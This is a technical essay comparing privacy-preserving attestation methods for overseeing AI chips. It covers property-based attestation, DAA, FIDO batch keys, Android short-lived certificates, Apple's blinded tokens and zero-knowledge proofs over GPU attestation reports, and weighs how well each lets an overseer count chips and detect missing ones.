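In *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms* (2004), Sadeghi and Stüble objected that reporting exact hashes shows attackers what they are attacking and lets verifiers discriminate between products. An online film service, for example, could refuse to serve computers that run Linux. It might do so without ill will, because nobody can evaluate every version of every operating system and it is easiest to accept a few popular ones.

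Installing a security patch can also make data unreadable to its owner. A TPM can "seal" data so that only a computer with particular measurements can decrypt it, and the patch changes those measurements.

Poritz, Schunter and colleagues at IBM made similar objections in *Property Attestation* (2004) and added that revealing the configuration limits the anonymity DAA provides. They conceded that exact hashes work well where machines have only a few stable configurations, as on a company's own network.

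An AI data centre is much like that company network. An overseer could easily keep up with the chipmaker's list of firmware hashes, because the list is short and an update would only add an entry. Discrimination would matter mainly if one overseer judged chips from rival countries. The objection about attackers applies most directly, because the overseer's records would help anyone who stole them.

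### A certificate for a hidden configuration

*A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) gives a full protocol for the idea. A certifier examines a configuration, then signs and publishes a certificate stating that the configuration has a certain property. After that, the certifier can stay offline.

The certifier works modulo a large number whose prime factors only it knows, and publishes four values, $Z$, $R_0$, $R_1$ and $S$. To certify that the configuration with measurement $m$ has property $p$, it picks numbers $e$ and $v$ and finds the $A$ for which

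$$Z = A^e \cdot R_0^m \cdot R_1^p \cdot S^v.$$

Finding $A$ means taking an $e$-th root, which is impractical without the prime factors. The three values $(A, e, v)$ are the certificate.

To attest, the security chip takes the measurement $m$ from its own registers, picks a random number $r$, and computes a commitment:

$$C = g^m \cdot h^r.$$

A commitment hides a measurement and prevents the prover from changing it later. In the toy group from the earlier sections, with $g = 2$, $h = 3$, $m = 5$ and $r = 4$, the commitment is $9 \times 12$, which leaves 16 after division by 23. But $m = 6$ with $r = 8$ also gives 16, and so does every other measurement with a suitable $r$, so nobody can work out $m$ from the 16 alone. To pass off a 5 as a 6, the prover would have to know which power of $g$ equals $h$, which is impractical to find in a group of realistic size.

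The chip signs $C$ together with the verifier's nonce and passes $C$, $r$ and the signature to the host. The host then disguises the certificate. It picks a random $w$ and replaces $A$ with $A' = A \cdot S^w$ and $v$ with $v' = v - we$. The equation still holds, because the two changes cancel:

$$A'^e \cdot S^{v'} = A^e \cdot S^{we} \cdot S^{v - we} = A^e \cdot S^v.$$

Finally, the host proves in zero knowledge that the $m$ in the certificate is the same as the $m$ in $C$. The proof uses random masks and a hashed challenge, much like a DAA signature. The verifier learns that a genuine chip measured some configuration that the certifier has approved for property $p$, but not which configuration it was or whether two proofs concern the same one.

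The chip can sign with a DAA key, which also hides its identity. As in DAA, privacy depends on the host, which on an AI server belongs to the operator. The operator should download the certificates for every approved configuration, because requesting only one would reveal which configuration it uses.

### Checking that the certificate still counts

A certifier may withdraw its approval when someone finds a flaw. The host then has to prove that its hidden measurement is not on a list of revoked ones. For each revoked measurement $m_j$, both sides compute $G_j = C / g^{m_j}$. If the hidden measurement is $m_j$, the powers of $g$ cancel and $G_j$ is exactly $h^r$. The host picks a random $b$ and sends

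$$D_j = (h^r / G_j)^b,$$

with a proof that it used the right $r$. The result is 1 if the configuration is revoked and something else if it is not. In the toy example, with $b = 2$, revoking 5 gives 1 and revoking 6 gives 4.

This resembles EPID's signature list, but it excludes a configuration instead of a chip. Chen and colleagues let the prover and verifier agree on the list without a third party. A verifier could misuse this by "revoking" one harmless configuration at a time to see which one makes the proof fail, so AI operators would want to accept only lists that the certifier had signed.

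The check also weakens the secrecy of old proofs, because it requires the host to send $f^r$ for a publicly known $f$. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could calculate $r$ from this value and then recover the measurement from $C$.

### An agreed list instead of a certifier

Two parties may not have a certifier they both trust. *Property-Based Attestation without a Trusted Third Party* (Chen, Löhr and colleagues, 2008) describes a protocol in which they agree on a list of acceptable configurations beforehand. The chip commits to its measurement and signs the commitment as before, and the host proves that the measurement is somewhere on the list.

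For each entry $m_j$, the host computes $y_j = C / g^{m_j}$. In the toy example, the entry 5 gives 12, which is $3^4$, and the host knows the exponent 4 because the chip chose it as $r$. The entry 6 gives 6, whose exponent the host does not know. The host must prove that it knows the exponent for one of these values without revealing which one.

The host uses a ring signature, which is a group signature without a manager. It has to answer a challenge for every entry on the list. It can fake an answer if it chooses the challenge itself, but all the challenges must add up to a hash that it can't predict, so it can choose every challenge except one. Answering the remaining one requires the real exponent. The verifier sees a full set of valid answers and can't tell which one is genuine.

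A short list gives little privacy, and a verifier can also narrow down the build by using a series of different lists. If a chip passes against a list of builds 1, 2 and 3 and then against a list of builds 3, 4 and 5, it is running build 3. Chen and colleagues recommend that the prover have a policy against this kind of narrowing and refuse lists that are too short.

The same problem arises with a certifier if only one configuration has the certified property. After an important security fix, the newest build might be the only one with no known flaws, so every chip that proved it had none would reveal its version.

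### Cost and prototypes

In both protocols, the chip computes one commitment and one ordinary signature regardless of list length, while the host's work grows with the list. At the number sizes the two papers suggest, each revoked configuration adds about 200 bytes to a proof in the 2006 protocol, and each accepted configuration adds 20 bytes to a proof in the 2008 protocol. Either overhead would be trivial for a dozen firmware builds.

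Neither paper reports an implementation. TPMs had no command for committing to a stored measurement and signing the result, though according to the 2008 paper, a firmware change would be enough to add one. Chu, Qin and Feng later called the TPM's share of the work a bottleneck that also made chips more expensive to produce. *A New Efficient Property-Based Attestation Protocol Based on Elliptic Curves* (Chu and Yu, 2012) proposes a version that gives the TPM less work.

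An AI chip would need a similar change. NVIDIA's GPUs would have to sign a commitment to a combined hash instead of 64 readable hashes and two version numbers, unless the host used a general-purpose proof system on the existing report.

### Three properties of an AI chip

The chipmaker, or a laboratory with access to the source code, could certify that a chip loaded approved firmware. A measurement at start-up is nearly enough to establish this, but it does not show whether someone later used a flaw to change the firmware. Chen and colleagues thought that verifiers could not rely on such measurements for PC operating systems because these were too easy to manipulate after start-up. A GPU's firmware is smaller and harder to reach, but the same concern applies.

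An operator could also attest with a new build and then reinstall an old, flawed one. *A practical property-based bootstrap architecture* (Korthaus, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2009) presents a defence against such rollbacks that works even if the TPM's owner is dishonest.

Suppose a rule caps interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, to make it harder to combine them for training large models. If the chipmaker sets the cap with fuses, it can certify the chip model once and no measurement is necessary. If firmware sets the cap, a start-up measurement is enough only if the certified firmware prevents the cap from changing while the chip is running. If the driver can raise the cap at any time, the chip has to report the current setting whenever the overseer asks. Even a correct report covers only the chip's own links. Operators also connect servers through separate network cards,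 so somebody would have to inspect the data centre to certify a limit on the whole cluster.

The chipmaker could certify from a chip's design that its performance is below a threshold. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, which is below a threshold of 21,000 however its owner configures it, so the performance class in its credential would be enough. A GB200 GPU has a TPP of about 40,000 and would be below the threshold only if it were held to about half its speed. The chipmaker could do that by permanently disabling part of the chip, and could then certify the result. If software capped the clock speed instead, the cap would have to be checked while the chip runs. A limit on an operator's total performance applies across all of its chips, so checking it requires counting them.

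The closest working example for properties that can change while a chip runs is *CloudMonatt* (Zhang and Lee, 2015), a cloud computing system that checks customers' virtual machines both at launch and during use. In one test, an attacker's virtual machine took so much processor time that another on the same server ran more than ten times slower. That server measured how long the victim ran, and a second server compared this with the time elapsed and detected that the victim was not getting its share.

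In tests that emulated the security hardware in software, launching a virtual machine took about 20% longer with attestation. Checks as often as every five seconds caused no measurable slowdown, though the authors note that this depends on how the system takes its measurements. A GPU could similarly count the data it sends over its links and report whether the rate exceeded a cap, provided that certified firmware did the counting.

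### What the certifier's signature proves

Sadeghi and Stüble would have preferred a component that worked out a system's properties by itself, but considered this difficult or even impossible in practice. Both sides therefore have to trust the certifier's judgement. Chen and colleagues add that certifiers are usually liable only for deliberate misconduct, not for weaknesses they failed to notice.

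Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, points out that a property certificate proves that the certifier signed it, but not that the certifier inspected anything. He proposes replacing the certifier with audit software that runs inside a protected environment such as an SGX enclave. The software tests the developer's secret source code, and the hardware signs a report linking a hash of the code to the results. A second protected program compiles the same code and signs a report linking the code's hash to the finished build. With both reports, a verifier who has not seen the code knows that the build comes from code that produced those results.

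For AI chips, this would let NVIDIA keep its firmware secret without asking an overseer to trust its claims about what the firmware does. The prototype is far from that, since it only runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script. Developers could also run many audits and present only the favourable ones, so Imamura recommends that verifiers specify in advance which audits they require.

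The audit moves trust to the maker of the protected environment. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current systems with equipment costing less than $1,000, and therefore wants a neutral party to host the audits. If the hardware later turns out to be vulnerable, the developer has to repeat the audits on repaired machines.

Imamura's scheme hides the source code but not the configuration, since the verifier still compares the running chip's exact hash with the one in the report. In *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large generative models, the verifier also receives the measurement itself and gets reference values from a trusted authority. A product that advertises "property attestation" may therefore reveal as much as ordinary attestation.

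### One faulty build in twelve

Suppose a certifier has approved twelve firmware builds as enforcing an interconnect limit. An operator has 1,000 chips, and each attests once a month from January to June, which makes 6,000 statements. In July a researcher finds that build 7 lets the operator switch the limit off.

An overseer with exact measurements can search its records and might find that 300 chips ran build 7 from February to April and that 60 still ran it in May and June, a total of 1,020 statements. It would then know when the operator could have exceeded the limit and with how many chips. It could also ask why the operator kept those 60 chips on the old build after updating the others.

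An overseer with only property proofs has 6,000 statements, each of which still proves that the chip ran one of twelve builds. Any number of them, from none to all, could have come from build 7. The overseer was also less likely to discover the fault. With exact measurements, it might have noticed that unusual traffic always came from sites running the same build.

Revoking build 7 only helps from July onwards. If the overseer demands new proofs on the day it announces the revocation, the 60 chips will fail. If it first gives operators two weeks to update, which is fairer and safer for honest operators, all 1,000 chips will probably pass and the overseer will learn nothing about the past.

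The 2006 protocol can be used to check old statements, although its designers don't propose this. The revocation check is a separate step that needs only the commitment, the measurement and $r$. If the operator has saved the $r$ from each statement, it can prove, one by one, that the commitments the overseer received in February do not contain build 7. In this example it could clear 4,980 statements but not the other 1,020. The overseer would learn nothing about the remaining eleven builds, and the saved values of $r$ would take up about 300 kilobytes.

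But an operator with something to hide could claim to have lost the numbers. The rules could treat every statement the operator failed to clear as coming from build 7, but then an honest operator with a broken disk would look guilty.

Sealed records avoid this dependence on the operator. Sadeghi and Stüble describe an earlier suggestion in which the computer encrypts its configuration so that only a trusted third party, such as the TPM's maker or a court, can read it, and the TPM signs the encrypted version. They criticised it because the verifier could not check anything at the time of attestation. An AI chip could give a property proof immediately and attach its encrypted measurement for later. The five holders of an opening key from the previous section could also hold the key that decrypts the measurement.

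They could even check a record for build 7 without decrypting it in full. If the record contains the elements $R$ and $N = M \cdot Z^r$, where $M$ now stands for the measurement and $Z$ for the holders' public key, they can divide $N$ by the value for build 7, raise $R$ and the quotient to the same secret random power, and decrypt the result. They get 1 if the record contains build 7 and a meaningless value otherwise.

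| What the overseer has | What it can learn in July about the 6,000 statements | Could it have noticed the fault earlier? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact measurements | Which 1,020 came from build 7, and the build behind every other one | Yes, by comparing builds |
| Property proofs only | Nothing | No |
| Proofs, with build 7 revoked in July | Nothing, though chips still on build 7 now fail | No |
| Proofs, with $r$ saved by the operator | Which 4,980 did not come from build 7, if the operator cooperates | No |
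| Proofs and sealed records | Which 1,020 came from build 7, if enough holders cooperate | Only if the holders decrypt records without a known fault |

The loss in the last column is the hardest to repair. Saved numbers or sealed records can recover most of what the overseer needs once somebody has named the faulty build, but neither helps the overseer search for a fault that nobody yet suspects. If AI chips used property proofs, someone else would need to watch for faults in each build, and the certifier is the obvious candidate.

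### A verifier that passes on only a verdict

Poritz and colleagues chose a simpler design without zero-knowledge proofs. A "verification proxy" stands between the machine and the verifier. The verifier sends the proxy a nonce and a list of the certifiers it trusts. The proxy obtains the machine's signed measurements over a confidential channel and looks up which properties those certifiers have assigned to the software. It then sends the verifier a signed list of those properties without revealing any hashes.

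NVIDIA's remote service works similarly, though its device tokens reveal more than a verdict. In CloudMonatt, the second server acts as the proxy.

A proxy can check anything it can observe, including conditions that change while the chip runs, and the chip needs no new cryptography. If the proxy keeps its records, it also solves the problem of the faulty build, because the overseer can ask in July how many statements came from build 7.

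In return, the operator has to trust the proxy to keep the data centre's configuration secret, and the overseer has to trust it to report honestly. With the 2006 protocol, if a certifier approves a bad build, others can find the mistake by examining the build, whereas a proxy can give one operator a false pass that leaves no trace outside the proxy's own records. The proxy also collects the configurations of every operator it serves, which makes it a more attractive target for attackers than any one data centre.

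Who runs the proxy therefore matters more than the technology it uses. If NVIDIA's remote service were the proxy, NVIDIA would learn little new, but a host state might not believe an American company's verdict or want it to hold the records. Poritz and colleagues suggest that a company could run a proxy for its own machines at its firewall. To make the verdict credible, the proxy would attest to its own software with exact hashes, which the overseer could check against a published version. They also describe running the proxy in an isolated compartment on the machine it checks.

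With either arrangement, no outsider would hold the operator's configurations. But the operator would then hold the records, so an overseer investigating build 7 would depend on the operator to have kept them.

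## Device attestation in phones, browsers and security keys

Property-based attestation hardly got beyond prototypes, and few people used DAA on their computer's TPM. Private attestation reached ordinary consumers through phones, browsers and security keys (small devices that people plug in or tap to log in to a website). The problem was similar to an AI overseer's, since a website may want to know that a device is genuine without being able to track its owner. The companies involved mostly solved it with simpler methods than DAA.

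### One key for 100,000 devices

The FIDO Alliance, an industry association, writes standards for logging in without a password. A security key that follows them creates a separate key pair, known as a passkey, for each website. When the security key registers with a site, it can also attest by signing the new passkey and its model number with an attestation key from the manufacturer. A bank might use this attestation to admit only models with a certain security rating, or to find customers whose model turns out to have a flaw.

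If every device had its own attestation key, two websites could compare records and find the customers they share. Manufacturers therefore put the same attestation key in every device in a batch. *FIDO Attestation* (Zaky, Wiseman and colleagues) puts the minimum batch size at more than 100,000 devices. Camenisch rejected this kind of key sharing for TPMs, but here each key is shared only within one batch.

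A larger batch gives more privacy, but a leak of its key does more damage. In a discussion among developers of the web standard, Lindemann (2019) argued for an upper limit of perhaps a few million devices, because a key shared by more devices is a more attractive target. Ackermann gave the example of a manufacturer with ten million devices and one key, which would have to revoke all ten million if a single device were compromised. With batches of 100,000, it would revoke only 1% of them, though that would still include 99,999 uncompromised devices.

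Websites can tolerate this because they rarely depend on attestation. A working group's *Security and Privacy Self‐Review* (2025) of the web standard describes attestation as off by default and unnecessary for most applications. A passkey can still log a user in after its device's attestation key has leaked.

A batch key for AI chips would have the same weaknesses as AMD's provider key. It would also give operators less privacy than security key owners get, because one company can buy a whole batch of GPUs.

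### The DAA option nobody built

Lindemann thought DAA offered a better combination of privacy and security, since each device would have its own private key and nobody could link two of its signatures. The FIDO Alliance left the basename, and therefore pseudonyms, out of its version because each passkey belongs to a single website and the attestation had to be just as hard to link. Without pseudonyms, however, a website could not have detected someone using one stolen secret to attest for thousands of devices.

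The first version of the web standard included the DAA option. PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* dates that version to March 2019. A year later, de Water (2020), in *Remove ECDAA?*, reported finding no support for the option in the source code of Firefox or of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. FIDO's public register of devices listed no devices that supported it either, and a security critique from 2018 seemed to have gone unanswered. Jones (2020) added that the working group had already decided not to register the algorithm identifier the option needed, so nobody could have used it. Langley (2020), in *Remove mentions of ECDAA*, deleted the option from the draft on 27 May.

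The current version, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), became a formal recommendation on 25 August 2026 and still has no DAA. It still includes the arrangement that DAA's designers wanted to replace, an "Attestation CA", which according to the standard used to be called a Privacy CA.

DAA was dropped because nobody had implemented it, so its removal is weak evidence about whether it would have worked. The Privacy CA's main practical drawback is that it must always be online. This matters less to companies like Apple and Google, whose devices contact their servers all the time, and it would matter little to NVIDIA, which already runs an attestation service.

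### Serial numbers for employers

Some employers want to identify individual devices, for example to revoke a security key when an employee leaves or to trace how a particular key was used before a break-in. FIDO's enterprise attestation therefore adds a serial number to the signed statement.

Enterprise attestation gives a device's serial number only to approved websites. In one version, the employer orders devices directly from the manufacturer and supplies a list of approved sites, which the manufacturer burns permanently into each device. According to Zaky and colleagues, manufacturers may not sell these devices on the open market. In another version, a browser managed by the employer controls which sites may request the number. The W3C standard requires the number to survive a factory reset and forbids including it in any other kind of attestation.

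In *Assigning Serial Number*, a developer writing as J B (2023) asked about the privacy risk of serial numbers. John Bradley, a contributor to the web standard, replied that even enterprise keys disclose the number only after the user agrees in an "appropriately scary" dialogue. The *Security and Privacy Self‐Review* still calls the feature "clearly a big privacy threat" and notes that it is disabled on consumer devices.

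An AI chip could follow the same rule and identify itself only to a few authorities on a list fixed at manufacture. This would suit an overseer looking for particular missing chips, and the chip would need only ordinary signatures. But it would protect the operator only from outsiders, not from the overseer. Unlike an employer, the overseer would be tracking devices it does not own, some of them in foreign countries. The fixed list also could not change when a treaty gained or lost a member.

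### Android's two-month certificates

Android phones have had to support attestation since Android 8.0, and apps use it to check that a cryptographic key is inside a phone's secure hardware. At first, manufacturers installed the attestation keys in the factory, and large batches of phones shared one key, as with security keys.

If such a key leaked, Google had to revoke it, or anyone with a copy could pass off a fake device as genuine. But services that checked for revocation then rejected honest owners' phones too. Bires (2022) writes in *Upgrading Android Attestation* that this could have a large impact on consumers as more services came to rely on attestation. Owners had to have the manufacturer repair the phone, according to XDA Developers' *Google's Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*.

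Google made a new method optional in Android 12 and mandatory in Android 13. It works as follows:

1. Each phone generates its own permanent key pair. The manufacturer reads out the public key and sends it to Google, while the private key never leaves the phone's secure hardware.
2. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, it generates a set of attestation keys and asks Google to certify them, signing the request with its permanent key.
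3. Google checks the request against the public key from the factory and returns certificates that generally last up to two months.
4. The phone gives each app a different attestation key, and asks for more when the certificates expire or it runs out.

With remote provisioning, Google can withhold new certificates from phones with a security flaw until their owners install the update, so the phones don't have to go back to the manufacturer. Google still relies on this method. Its *High Assurance Digital Credentials on Android* covers remote provisioning as part of proving to issuers of digital identity documents that a phone's keys are genuine.

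A participant in *Attestation key provisioning server choice*, a forum thread about the privacy-focused Android variant GrapheneOS, asked whether giving each app on each phone its own key is less private than sharing one key among 100,000 phones. It is less private within a single app, because the app can recognise the phone until the key changes. But two apps cannot compare keys to learn that they share a customer, and a leaked key no longer affects anyone else's phone.

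Google could still link a phone's certificates if it kept a single record of which phone received which ones. According to Bires, the server that checks a phone's permanent key has no access to the attestation keys, so Google cannot connect the two. But Google runs both that server and the one that handles the attestation keys, and phone owners must trust it to keep them separate. The vehicle credential system is stricter because it requires different organisations to run the parts that could together track a car.

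NVIDIA could adopt much of this. If future GPUs generated their own identity keys, as phones do, NVIDIA would not hold copies that it could use to calculate a chip's pseudonyms. For a monthly count, each GPU could get one certificate a month, and the overseer would discard any statement whose key it had already seen.

### Apple's blinded tokens

Websites often make visitors solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. With Private Access Tokens, which Apple presented in 2022, an iPhone or Mac can instead prove that it is genuine. The tokens are based on Privacy Pass, an architecture from the IETF, which develops internet standards.

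In Privacy Pass, an attester checks the visitor's device, an issuer signs a token, and the website accepts it. Apple is the attester for its own devices. According to the technical blog Educated Guesswork, Apple checks that the hardware is valid and that the owner's iCloud account is in good standing, and it can limit how many tokens one device gets. The first two issuers were Cloudflare and Fastly, which deliver web pages for other sites.

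The issuer signs the token without seeing it, by means of a blind signature. In the RSA version, the issuer publishes two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and keeps a third number, $d$, secret. The numbers fit together so that raising something to the power $e$ and then to the power $d$ gives back the original, modulo $n$. The device picks a token $m$ and a random number $r$, and sends the issuer $m \cdot r^e$. The issuer raises this to the power $d$:

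$$(m \cdot r^e)^d = m^d \cdot r.$$

The device divides by $r$ and is left with $m^d$, a valid signature on a token that the issuer has never seen.

In a toy example, $n = 33$, $e = 3$ and $d = 7$, and all results are remainders after division by 33. A device with the token 5 picks $r = 2$, computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$, and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes $7^7$, which gives 28, and returns it. The device divides 28 by $r$ to get 14, then sends 5 and 14 to the website, which checks that $14^3$ gives 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and it cannot recover the token from these because other tokens could also have produced the 7. For example, the token 2 with $r = 26$ does so.

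Apple therefore knows the device and its owner's account but not which website requested the token. The issuer may know the website but not the device. The website learns only that some device passed Apple's checks.

Limiting how often a device can visit a particular site is harder, because one party seems to need to know both the device's identity and the website's policy. According to the IETF draft *Private Access Tokens* (2021), that party could easily track people, so the draft divides the knowledge between several parties. *Rate-Limited Token Issuance Protocol* (Hendrickson, Iyengar and colleagues, 2024) develops this into an experimental variant with a separate limit for each website.

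The IETF architecture for Privacy Pass also allows one organisation to be attester, issuer and website at once, so a system called "Privacy Pass" does not necessarily separate these roles. A token does not have to involve a hardware check. *PST VS PAT* describes Private State Tokens, a related browser feature in which a website, typically an anti-fraud service, issues the tokens and decides what they mean.

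For AI chips, NVIDIA could be the attester, a separate organisation could be the issuer, and the overseer would take the website's place. The server hosting the GPU could do the blinding, so the GPU would only have to produce its existing attestation report. If each chip were limited to one token per month, the overseer could just count tokens.

The blinding would hold even if all three organisations shared their records, but they could still identify chips from the timing. If a GPU's token reached the overseer a second after NVIDIA checked that GPU, the organisations could match the two events. To prevent this, operators would need to collect the whole month's tokens before submitting them in random order.

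A finished token is also not tied to the chip used to obtain it, so one operator could send its tokens to another that wanted to hide missing GPUs. Companies can also lend each other chips under DAA, but a shared monthly basename reveals when the same chip responds twice. With tokens, the issuer and NVIDIA would have to enforce the limit across all operators, and the overseer could not check that they had.

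### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023, Google engineers proposed Web Environment Integrity, a similar kind of attestation for browsers in general. A web page could request a signed verdict on the device and software the browser was running on. The browser would get the verdict from an attester, such as Google Play on an Android phone, and the website's server would check the signature. The verdict would include the attester's name and its assessment of whether the device was trustworthy. The engineers also asked for opinions on adding the browser's identity and a way to limit requests from one device. They hoped websites would use the verdicts against bots, fake accounts and cheating in games.

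Mozilla, which makes Firefox, opposed the plan, as did the companies behind the Brave and Vivaldi browsers. Their main concern was that websites could turn away everyone whose device or browser a few large companies had not approved, including honest people with an unusual operating system, a new browser or a phone whose software they had replaced. Sadeghi and Stüble had made nearly the same objection in 2004. They proposed hiding the device's configuration, but that does not help if the only property a device can prove is one company's approval. Android's attestation already depends on such approval to some extent, since Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* links the trusted root certificate to phones that have passed the tests for carrying Google's apps.

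The engineers had anticipated the objection and were considering a "holdback", in which the browser would act as if it did not support attestation for a small percentage of device-website pairs. A website that refused every visitor without a verdict would then lose some genuine customers, so it would have a reason to treat verdicts as only one signal among several. Critics doubted that this incentive would last, because websites that wanted reliable verdicts would press for the holdback's removal, and some might accept the lost customers.

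Google abandoned the proposal in November 2023 and said it would test a narrower feature for media embedded in Android apps. Apple's tokens had caused much less controversy the year before, probably because only Apple devices could get them, so a site that required one would have lost most of its visitors. Chrome and Android together had enough users that a site could have imposed such a requirement without losing too many visitors.

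A holdback, in which a random share of chips do not attest each month, would defeat the purpose of chip oversight. Suppose delivery records show 1,000 H100s at a site and the holdback is 5%. About 50 chips would not attest, give or take seven, so an operator could sell ten chips and the overseer would probably not notice.

### Admitting devices and finding missing ones

Consumer services use attestation to decide whether to admit a device, and they can tolerate some fraud. A bank does well if it stops 99% of fake devices. But if 1% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s went missing, those 1,000 chips would have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, above the American threshold of 12 million.

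Refusing service to devices that fail attestation also works better for phones than for AI chips. Someone whose phone fails may lose access to a banking app, and so wants to fix the problem. The buyer of a smuggled GPU wants nothing from the overseer and can ignore its requests. According to the *Security and Privacy Self‐Review*, some browsers even let users withhold their device's attestation. A chip rule would have to require operators to explain any failure to respond.

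Phones and AI chips also differ in who owns them. So many people own phones that a device's model reveals little about its owner, whereas a few companies own most AI chips and states own some. A state could also afford far more elaborate attacks on a chip's key than most people who want to fake a phone.

| Consumer method | Could an overseer recognise two statements from one chip? | Could the chipmaker exclude a chip reported missing? |
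|---|---|---|
| Batch key | No | Only by revoking the whole batch |
| Enterprise attestation | Yes, permanently | Yes |
| Short-lived certificates | Yes, until the certificate expires | Yes, at the next renewal |
| Blinded tokens | No, but a limit of one token per chip allows a count | Yes, by refusing it new tokens |

Short-lived certificates come closest to what a monthly count needs. They work with the ordinary signatures that GPUs already produce, and the overseer can discard duplicates without relying only on the issuer's limit. Their weak point would be the separation between the server that checks a chip's identity and the one that signs its new keys. Google runs both for Android. For AI chips, two organisations would have to split the work, and operators and host states would have to believe that no single government could force both to hand over their records.

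## Zero-knowledge proofs over existing attestations

An operator could keep a GPU's ordinary attestation private and send the overseer a zero-knowledge proof that the attestation is valid. This would leave the GPU and its certificates as they are, whereas short-lived certificates and blinded tokens change how a device gets its keys or tokens. Software on the operator's server would generate the proof, so the method could work for GPUs that NVIDIA has already sold.

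DAA would need at least new firmware, because the chip has to use its secret in a special calculation. Today's GPUs produce only conventional ECDSA signatures, so the operator has to create a zero-knowledge proof about a signature the GPU has already made.

### Hiding the signer's key

Cloudflare wanted people to prove they were human by tapping a security key instead of solving a CAPTCHA, but the device's certificate reveals its manufacturing batch. *ZKAttest* (Faz-Hernández, Ladd and Maram, 2021) describes a proof that one of the keys on a public list signed a message, without revealing which key.

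An ECDSA signature can take the form of a group element $R$, computed from a fresh random number, and a number $z$. Let $t$ be the hash of the message, $r$ a number computed from $R$, and $Q$ the signer's public key. The signature is valid if

$$Q = R^z / P^{t/r}.$$

Normally the verifier receives $R$ and $z$ and already knows $Q$. In ZKAttest, the prover reveals $R$ but hides $z$ and $Q$ in commitments, and proves that the hidden values satisfy the equation. A second proof shows that the hidden $Q$ is on the list.

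In the toy group from the earlier sections, the chip with the secret 7 has the public key $2^7 = 13$. Suppose it signs a message with $t = 3$ and gets $R = 16$, $r = 5$ and $z = 3$. Then $R^z = 16^3 = 2$ and $2^{t/r} = 2^{3/5} = 9$. Dividing 2 by 9 in the group gives 13, the chip's public key. The verifier would see only $R = 16$ and the message, and would learn that some key on the list fits the signature.

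Cloudflare's demonstration ran in a web browser. It took up to ten seconds to produce a proof and half a second to check one, and lists of several thousand keys did not slow it noticeably.

Part of that speed came from a risky shortcut. Each proof repeats a test 128 times, and a cheat has a one in two chance of passing each repetition. The demonstration's verifier checked only 20 randomly chosen repetitions, which was supposed to let through one forgery in a million. In *CDLS*, Celi, Levin and Rowell found gaps in ZKAttest's security proof and a forgery that exploits the shortcut and needs little computation. A forger could, for example, keep altering a fake proof on its own computer until 90 of the 128 repetitions passed, which would take about 300,000 tries. The verifier would then pick 20 repetitions from among those 90 about once in 2,300 attempts. Celi and colleagues also published a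 repaired scheme, and their software runs about ten times faster than Cloudflare's.

Even the repaired scheme would not hide enough for a GPU. The verifier sees the signed message, which for a GPU is the report with all its firmware hashes. It also sees $R$, and the signature on a GPU's Device Identity Certificate never changes, so the same $R$ would appear every month and identify the chip. Faz-Hernández and colleagues point out this limit.

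### Hiding the whole document

*Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024), by Matteo Frigo and abhi shelat of Google, describes a proof that hides the message, the signature and the signer's private details. Google Wallet uses it to let people prove their age from a digital identity document without showing the document. The phone proves that a state signed the document, that the document gives the holder's age as over 18 and has not expired, and that it names a key held in the phone's secure hardware. The last check stops people from lending each other their documents.

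The prover writes all the checks as a circuit, a list of additions and multiplications that gives zero only if every check succeeds. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm the calculation by asking random questions. The answers would reveal hidden data, so the prover adds a random mask to each one and commits to the masks. It then proves that the unmasked answers would have satisfied the verifier. The prover generates the questions with a hash function instead of receiving them from the verifier, so it can send the whole proof at once.

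The 2024 paper reports 60 milliseconds to prove one ECDSA signature and 1.2 seconds for a full identity document on a phone. *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (Frigo and shelat, 2025) compares this with an earlier tool that needed 140 seconds for one signature. Earlier tools had to simulate the curve's arithmetic in a different number system, while Frigo and shelat's circuit works directly in the curve's own. By March 2026, *libZK* (Frigo, shelat and colleagues, 2026) reported proving one signature in 16.7 milliseconds and three in 38.3 milliseconds on a recent Mac.

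In *Vega*, Kaviani and Setty (2026) measured three systems on the same machine, using a 1,920-byte driving licence. Longfellow is the published version of Frigo and shelat's scheme.

| System | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Needs a trusted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent | 182 ms | 89 ms | 16 kB | Yes |
| Longfellow | 501 ms | 244 ms | 325 kB | No |
| Vega | 92 ms | 23 ms | 108 kB | No |

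The comparison somewhat favors Vega, because Vega used 16 processor threads and Longfellow used one. On a single thread, Vega took 237 milliseconds. It also does part of the work before the verifier's challenge arrives.

A trusted setup generates the system's public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Rival states therefore have good reason to avoid Crescent, despite its small proofs. Longfellow also suits long-lived hardware better than Vega, because its security depends only on a hash function, while Vega uses elliptic curves that a quantum computer could break.

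### A proof about one GPU

To apply this to AI chips, the operator would request an ordinary report from a GPU, with the overseer's challenge as the nonce. Its server would then prove five things at once:

1. An accepted NVIDIA key signed the chip's device certificate, the key in that certificate signed the attestation certificate, and the attestation key signed the report.
2. The report contains the overseer's challenge.
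3. The firmware measurements are on the approved list.
4. The chip's serial number is not on the revocation list.
5. The proof carries the chip's correct tag for the month.

The certificates above the device certificate come from the driver, not the GPU, so many chips probably share them. The overseer could check these once against NVIDIA's root and publish the keys it accepts. The proof would then only have to show that one of those keys signed the device certificate.

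| Check | Public input | Hidden input |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine chip | The accepted NVIDIA keys | The certificates, their signatures and which NVIDIA key applies |
| Freshness | The overseer's challenge | The rest of the report |
| Firmware | The approved list | The 64 hashes and the version numbers |
| Revocation | The key that signs the revocation list, and the list's date | The chip's serial number |
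| Counting | The month, the tag and the performance class | The secret behind the tag |

For revocation, Frigo and shelat have the issuer sign each pair of neighboring revoked serial numbers. If NVIDIA has revoked 120, 350 and 900, it signs the pairs (120, 350) and (350, 900), each with the date of the list. Chip 407 can then prove that its number lies strictly between the two numbers in a signed pair, without revealing the pair. Chip 350 cannot produce this proof because its number is not strictly between the numbers in either pair.

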